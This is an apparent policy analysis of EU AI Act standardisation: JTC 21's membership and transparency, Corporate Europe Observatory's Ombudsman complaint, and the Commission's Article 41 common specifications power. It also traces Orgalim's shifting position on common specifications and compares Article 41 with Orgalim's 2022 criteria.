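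A year later, by contrast, the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, citing a JTC 21 questionnaire launched in March 2025. The results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, so outsiders cannot check the response rate or the categories.

The two counts may be closer than they look. If all 29 "others" in Corporate Europe Observatory's list were officials or independents, the non-industry share would be 45%. Reclassifying seven of the 24 consultants as independents would then raise it above half. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whom the consultants work for, which JTC 21's rules do not require them to make public.

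Numbers are also a poor guide to influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that at most five people actually write the standards. Small Business Standards, one of the four EU-funded groups, leads the working group on risk management and quality management, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. However, insiders described sectoral lobbies other than Big Tech as negligible. There is little sign that Orgalim's industries drive work on AI standards, though they may well drive work on machinery standards.

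### The complaint to the Ombudsman

On 16 July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The organisation wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, make consultants declare their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

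The Commission replied that those rules would not work for standards. Expert group members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, and applying this requirement to JTC 21 would exclude companies that make AI systems and deprive it of their expertise. This is a good reason not to ban conflicts of interest, but experts could still disclose them by naming their employers and keep drafting. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model.

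The Commission made a stronger case on its own supervision. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft AI standards. The Commission also decided to have its own staff assess the finished AI standards, instead of the outside consultants it often uses. Orgalim's proposals for improving the consultants' work therefore matter less for AI than for other products.

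Access to the drafting process remains legally uncertain. The Commission says it must refuse requests for minutes and similar documents if disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out that the Court had not decided whether such an interest exists for minutes and lists of participants.

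The European Ombudsman decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the result two days later. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. But the Ombudsman made a series of suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open.

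The suggestions are not binding, but new legislation could be. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists new transparency and inclusivity requirements among the contents of the Commission's October 2026 proposal for a new Standardisation Regulation. Orgalim already sets conditions for other organisations that might help write technical requirements: transparent criteria for participation, and no entry barriers such as membership fees. The national bodies through which experts join JTC 21 can charge such fees, according to Camille Dornier, who followed the committee's work for the European consumer organisation BEUC. In its paper, Orgalim does not ask CEN and CENELEC's members to drop the fees.

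## Common specifications as the Commission's fallback

If CEN and CENELEC do not deliver usable AI standards, the Commission can write the technical requirements itself and adopt them as common specifications. A company that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a cited harmonised standard. Orgalim first wanted this power removed from the AI Act and later proposed conditions for its use.

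### How Article 41 works

The rules are in the EU AI Act's *Article 41 Common Specifications*. The Commission must first have asked a European standards body for a harmonised standard, and one of four things must have gone wrong:

- None of the standards bodies accepted the request.
- The standards did not arrive by the deadline.
- The standards do not deal sufficiently with fundamental rights.
- The standards do not comply with the request.

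The Official Journal must also not list a harmonised standard for the requirements in question, and there must be no prospect of one being listed "within a reasonable period", which the Act does not define.

Before drafting common specifications, the Commission must tell the committee of national representatives overseeing EU standardisation that it considers the conditions met. While drafting, it must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry, civil society and academia. National representatives then vote on the draft and can block it by a qualified majority.

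The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the specification covers. A provider may choose another solution, but must then show that the solution meets the requirements at least as well. The specification therefore becomes a benchmark even for companies that do not use it. If a government thinks a specification falls short of the Act, it can tell the Commission why, and the Commission may amend the specification.

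Common specifications are meant to be temporary. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard that covers the same requirements, it must repeal the specification or the part that overlaps. Article 41 provides no transition period.

For high-risk systems, the Commission can adopt common specifications only for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Quality management is in Article 17, so the Commission could not have replaced EN 18286 with a common specification. For the same reason, the citation of EN 18286 in October 2026 does not stop the Commission from adopting a common specification on accuracy or human oversight, for example.

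### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

The Commission's original proposal gave it much more freedom:

| Condition | 2021 proposal | Adopted Article 41 |
|---|---|---|
| No standard exists | Sufficient by itself | The Commission must have requested one, and the standards bodies must have refused or missed the deadline |
| The standard is inadequate | Sufficient if the Commission considers it so | The standard must fail to comply with the request or fall short on fundamental rights |
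| Specific fundamental rights concerns | Sufficient if the Commission sees a need to address them | Only if the requested standards deal with them insufficiently |
| Specific safety concerns | Sufficient if the Commission sees a need to address them | No separate ground |
| Citation in prospect | Irrelevant | Rules out common specifications |
| Subject matter | High-risk requirements | High-risk requirements and obligations for general-purpose AI models |

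Under the proposal, the Commission could have adopted common specifications without going through the standards bodies. It now has to ask them for a standard first and can act only if that process fails. But legislators also extended the power to cover general-purpose AI models.

The Commission cannot use the fundamental rights ground to adopt a common specification for requirements already covered by a standard it has cited, even if that standard is weak on rights. It therefore has to spot the weakness before citing the standard or withdraw the citation afterwards.

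### How Orgalim's position developed

In its amendments of 9 March 2022, Orgalim proposed deleting Article 41, which would let the Commission adopt common specifications. It called this power unnecessary and contrary to the principles of the New Legislative Framework. It argued that standardisation "is, and should remain, market driven", whereas nobody knew how the Commission would develop its specifications or which experts would write them. It added that companies might then leave standards work.

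Six months later, Orgalim set out conditions for common specifications instead. Its *Criteria for common specifications* (2022), dated 27 September, concerns EU product law in general, not only AI. Orgalim still doubted that common specifications would work, but the Commission had described them as a fallback in its standardisation strategy that February. Orgalim supported the Commission's plan for a common approach across product laws.

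Orgalim would allow common specifications if the standards bodies did not accept a request in time, or if they missed the deadline without asking for a justified extension. It would rule them out if:

- the agreed timetable turned out to be too short to reach consensus;
- the standards bodies had justified a reasonable delay, caused for example by intensive technical examination or by extra requirements from the Commission; or
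- the standard was finished but the Commission was dissatisfied with its quality. In that case the Commission should explain the problem in detail and give the standards body time to fix it.

In February 2023 Orgalim addressed the AI Act again in a joint statement with eleven other industry associations, representing sectors from home appliances to medical technology. They called common specifications a temporary and exceptional fallback for cases where harmonised standards did not exist and were unlikely to appear within a reasonable time. They also wanted an impact assessment beforehand and early involvement of industry.

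Orgalim was more critical in its December 2025 paper on the whole standards system, which called common specifications "a serious deviation from the NLF". It preferred the substitutes described earlier, namely temporary Technical Specifications and endorsed lists of existing standards, and welcomed the "European Agile Specifications" that CEN and CENELEC had just introduced. Yet it also wanted its proposed "process owner" to oversee the development of common specifications and review existing ones, so it evidently expected them to stay.

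Orgalim's two papers from spring 2026 add little. *Strengthening the New Legislative Framework (NLF)* (April 2026) mentions common specifications only in connection with a pending package of amendments to product law. Orgalim regretted that the package had no impact assessment and asked legislators not to copy parts of it into the NLF without one. *The European Product Act* (May 2026) does not mention common specifications and refers to the December paper for Orgalim's position on standards.

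Orgalim's position therefore changed mainly in 2022, when it stopped calling for common specifications to be deleted and accepted them conditionally. Since then it has consistently wanted harmonised standards first and common specifications only as a last resort. It may have changed its view on how long a common specification should remain valid. In 2022 it wanted 18 months of validity after the citation of an equivalent standard, but in 2025 it wanted the standard to replace the common specification as soon as it was available.

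The final Article 41 matches some of the September 2022 criteria:

| What Orgalim wanted | Adopted Article 41 |
|---|---|
| The Commission requests a standard first | Yes |
| A justified extension blocks common specifications | Not in itself, though a citation expected within a reasonable period does |
| Standards bodies get time to improve a poor standard | No such right |
| Stakeholders help develop the content | The Commission consults the advisory forum |
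| The committee on standards examines the specification | The Commission has to inform the committee before drafting |
| Use is voluntary | Yes, but a provider that chooses another solution must justify it |
| An 18-month overlap with the new standard | No, the Commission must repeal the specification on citation |

None of this shows that Orgalim caused the changes. Other associations asked for similar limits, and legislators wrote similar conditions into the Machinery Regulation in 2023.

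### Orgalim's objections and the replies

It is still unclear who would write the common specifications, as Orgalim has asked. Article 41 specifies whom the Commission must consult but not who drafts the text. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, raises the same problem for product law in general and asks whether the process would be as open and consensus-based as standardisation. Commission officials know the subject from reviewing all of JTC 21's drafts, but reviewing a test method for a camera is easier than devising one. Starting from JTC 21's drafts would probably be quickest, though the Commission would presumably need permission from CEN and CENELEC to use them.

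Orgalim defends consensus on practical grounds as well as on principle. It points out that companies may not use a standard that lacks broad support, and that an unused standard helps nobody. This argument is weaker for common specifications under the AI Act, because a company that ignores them has to justify its alternative. JTC 21's process has also relied less on consensus since the shortcuts of October 2025.

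The prediction that experts would leave has not come true so far. The Commission had proposed Article 41 before JTC 21 existed, and experts still joined the committee. Adopting a common specification might have a stronger effect. Companies that had paid for years of drafting would see the Commission replace the result, and might hesitate to send experts next time.

Orgalim is probably right that common specifications are not necessarily faster to produce than harmonised standards. The Commission needed almost a year just to adapt its standardisation request to the final Act, and the request contains no test methods. Work on common specifications could also draw on the same small pool of experts and delay the standards.

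In December 2025 Orgalim added that some participants might deliberately obstruct a standard if they expected to do better from a common specification. That could happen, but without the fallback, anyone who prefers weaker or later rules gains from delay, because nothing replaces the missing standard. Late AI standards helped bring about a postponement of the law itself, which shows that delay can benefit those who want later rules, although it does not mean that anyone in JTC 21 stalled on purpose.

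Without the fallback, the Commission would also have little leverage over late drafters beyond progress reports and new deadlines. Orgalim opposes penalties for late drafters, and under its 2022 criteria they could prevent common specifications for as long as they could justify the delay.

The Commission's main argument for common specifications is about cost. According to Kommerskollegium, it presents them as a way for businesses to avoid expensive outside assessment when standards are missing. The document supporting its latest proposal includes a chapter on the burdens that missing standards place on businesses (European Commission, 2025).

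This argument is difficult for Orgalim to answer. If a lift uses AI to detect people in the doorway, one missing standard can force its manufacturer to pay for outside assessment, as with other products in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I. A common specification could fill the gap. Orgalim's substitutes, a Technical Specification or an endorsed list, might help the manufacturer design the lift and document its safety, but they would not remove the need for outside assessment unless legislators changed the Act.

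Consumer and rights groups have a different reason to want a fallback. If industry makes up much of JTC 21, as Corporate Europe Observatory's count suggests, consensus could produce standards that omit protections companies find expensive. The Commission needs some remedy for that, but Article 41 is only a partial one because governments have the vote and civil society is only consulted.

### Two tests for the same missed deadlines

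The author's own analysis below considers whether the delays in JTC 21 would justify common specifications. It covers the missing standards for Articles 9 to 15 and compares Article 41 with Orgalim's criteria of September 2022.

The first conditions for common specifications under Article 41 are met. The Commission requested the standards, CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline of 31 August 2025, and the Commission has not cited a standard for these articles. The remaining condition is that no citation is expected within a reasonable period, and whether it is met depends on the date of the assessment.

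In September 2025, JTC 21 expected to deliver its first standards in the second half of 2026, while the first high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026. Standards delivered after the rules apply are arguably too late, so the Commission would have had a good case for adopting common specifications. That case is partly hypothetical because Article 41, which allows the Commission to adopt them, did not apply until August 2026 on the Act's original timetable.

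The postponement of the law weakened the Commission's case. On the current timetable, companies would have the remaining standards about eight months before the first of the postponed rules applies, which looks reasonable. If the standards are still missing in mid-2027, the time left will be much harder to call reasonable.

By each of Orgalim's criteria, the Commission should not adopt common specifications. The criteria rule them out when the timetable is too short for consensus, and the replacement request left ten weeks for work that normally takes years. They also rule them out when a delay is justified, and JTC 21 has given reasons for its delay.

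| Date | Article 41 | Orgalim's 2022 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Arguably met for the first high-risk rules | Not met, because the deadline was too short |
| December 2026 | Probably not met, because citation may come in early 2027 | Not met |
| Mid-2027, if standards are still missing | Probably met | Probably not met, if the standards bodies can justify the delay |

The two tests differ most in the third row. Article 41 is concerned with when companies will have a standard, while Orgalim's criteria depend on whether the drafters had a good excuse. An unrealistic deadline is a good reason not to blame JTC 21, but a weaker reason to leave manufacturers without a standard. Orgalim's criteria set no point at which manufacturers' need for a standard outweighs the drafters' excuse.

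### No plans for AI, but wider use in other product law

Commission officials have told EU lawmakers that they were not considering common specifications under the AI Act despite the delays to standards, according to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. The officials did not rule them out for good. There is no sign that the Commission has changed its mind since, and the postponement gave it less reason to. Its position could change if the remaining standards are delayed well into 2027.

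In other product law the Commission has gone further. In May 2025, in its Omnibus IV simplification package, it proposed adding common specifications to sixteen laws, beyond the ten that already provided for them. The Commission could use them if standards did not exist, were unavailable or were insufficient, or if there was an urgent need. These grounds were close to the wording that legislators had rejected for the AI Act. Kommerskollegium says the proposal was vague about when the Commission could use common specifications and did not explicitly require it to consider harmonised standards first.

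The copyright dispute that followed the Right to Know judgment is part of the reason. Kommerskollegium reports that the Commission has received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024. The split that Orgalim feared had partly begun before it published its December 2025 paper. Common specifications do not solve the problem by themselves, because the Commission would face the same copyright question if it based them on ISO or IEC texts.

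Industry groups replied in July 2025 with DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025). They warned of a "parallel structure" and of barriers to trade if European specifications departed from international standards. They blamed the delays largely on unrealistic dates, such as those in the AI Act, and on the Commission's own assessments. According to a footnote, the outside consultants had approved an average of only 19% of the harmonised standards they assessed as of August 2022. The figure alone does not show whether the assessments were too strict or the drafts were poor. If common specifications had to exist, the signatories wanted the conditions in the Machinery Regulation as the model.

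It is unclear whether Orgalim signed Confindustria's *Joint Statement on the European Commission's Common Specifications Initiative* (2025). The statement names BusinessEurope and Eurochambres among the organisations behind it, and FEM, the European materials handling federation, says it co-signed. Neither source mentions Orgalim. The statement's arguments are close to Orgalim's, but that does not prove that Orgalim took part.

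Common specifications also drew criticism from outside industry. In comments circulated by the Council of the EU, one delegation opposed using them for manufacturers' quality management systems, where it wanted recognised international standards to remain the only source of the presumption of conformity. The Council reported that by September 2025 its presidency had revised the provisions at governments' request, following an approach already agreed for another law.

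Parliament and Council negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *New wave of EU simplifications for small mid-cap companies approved*. Radiocor's *Imprese* reports that on 24 November Parliament adopted the regulation by 622 votes to 2, with 38 abstentions, and a companion directive by a similar margin. The Council still had to formally adopt both.

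The regulation will apply 30 months after it enters into force, in mid-2029 at the earliest. It does not amend the AI Act, so Article 41 stays as it is. But a European Parliament summary lists the Machinery Regulation among the laws in the Commission's proposal. The forklift's maker will have to look to the Machinery Regulation for a fallback if standards for its AI are missing.
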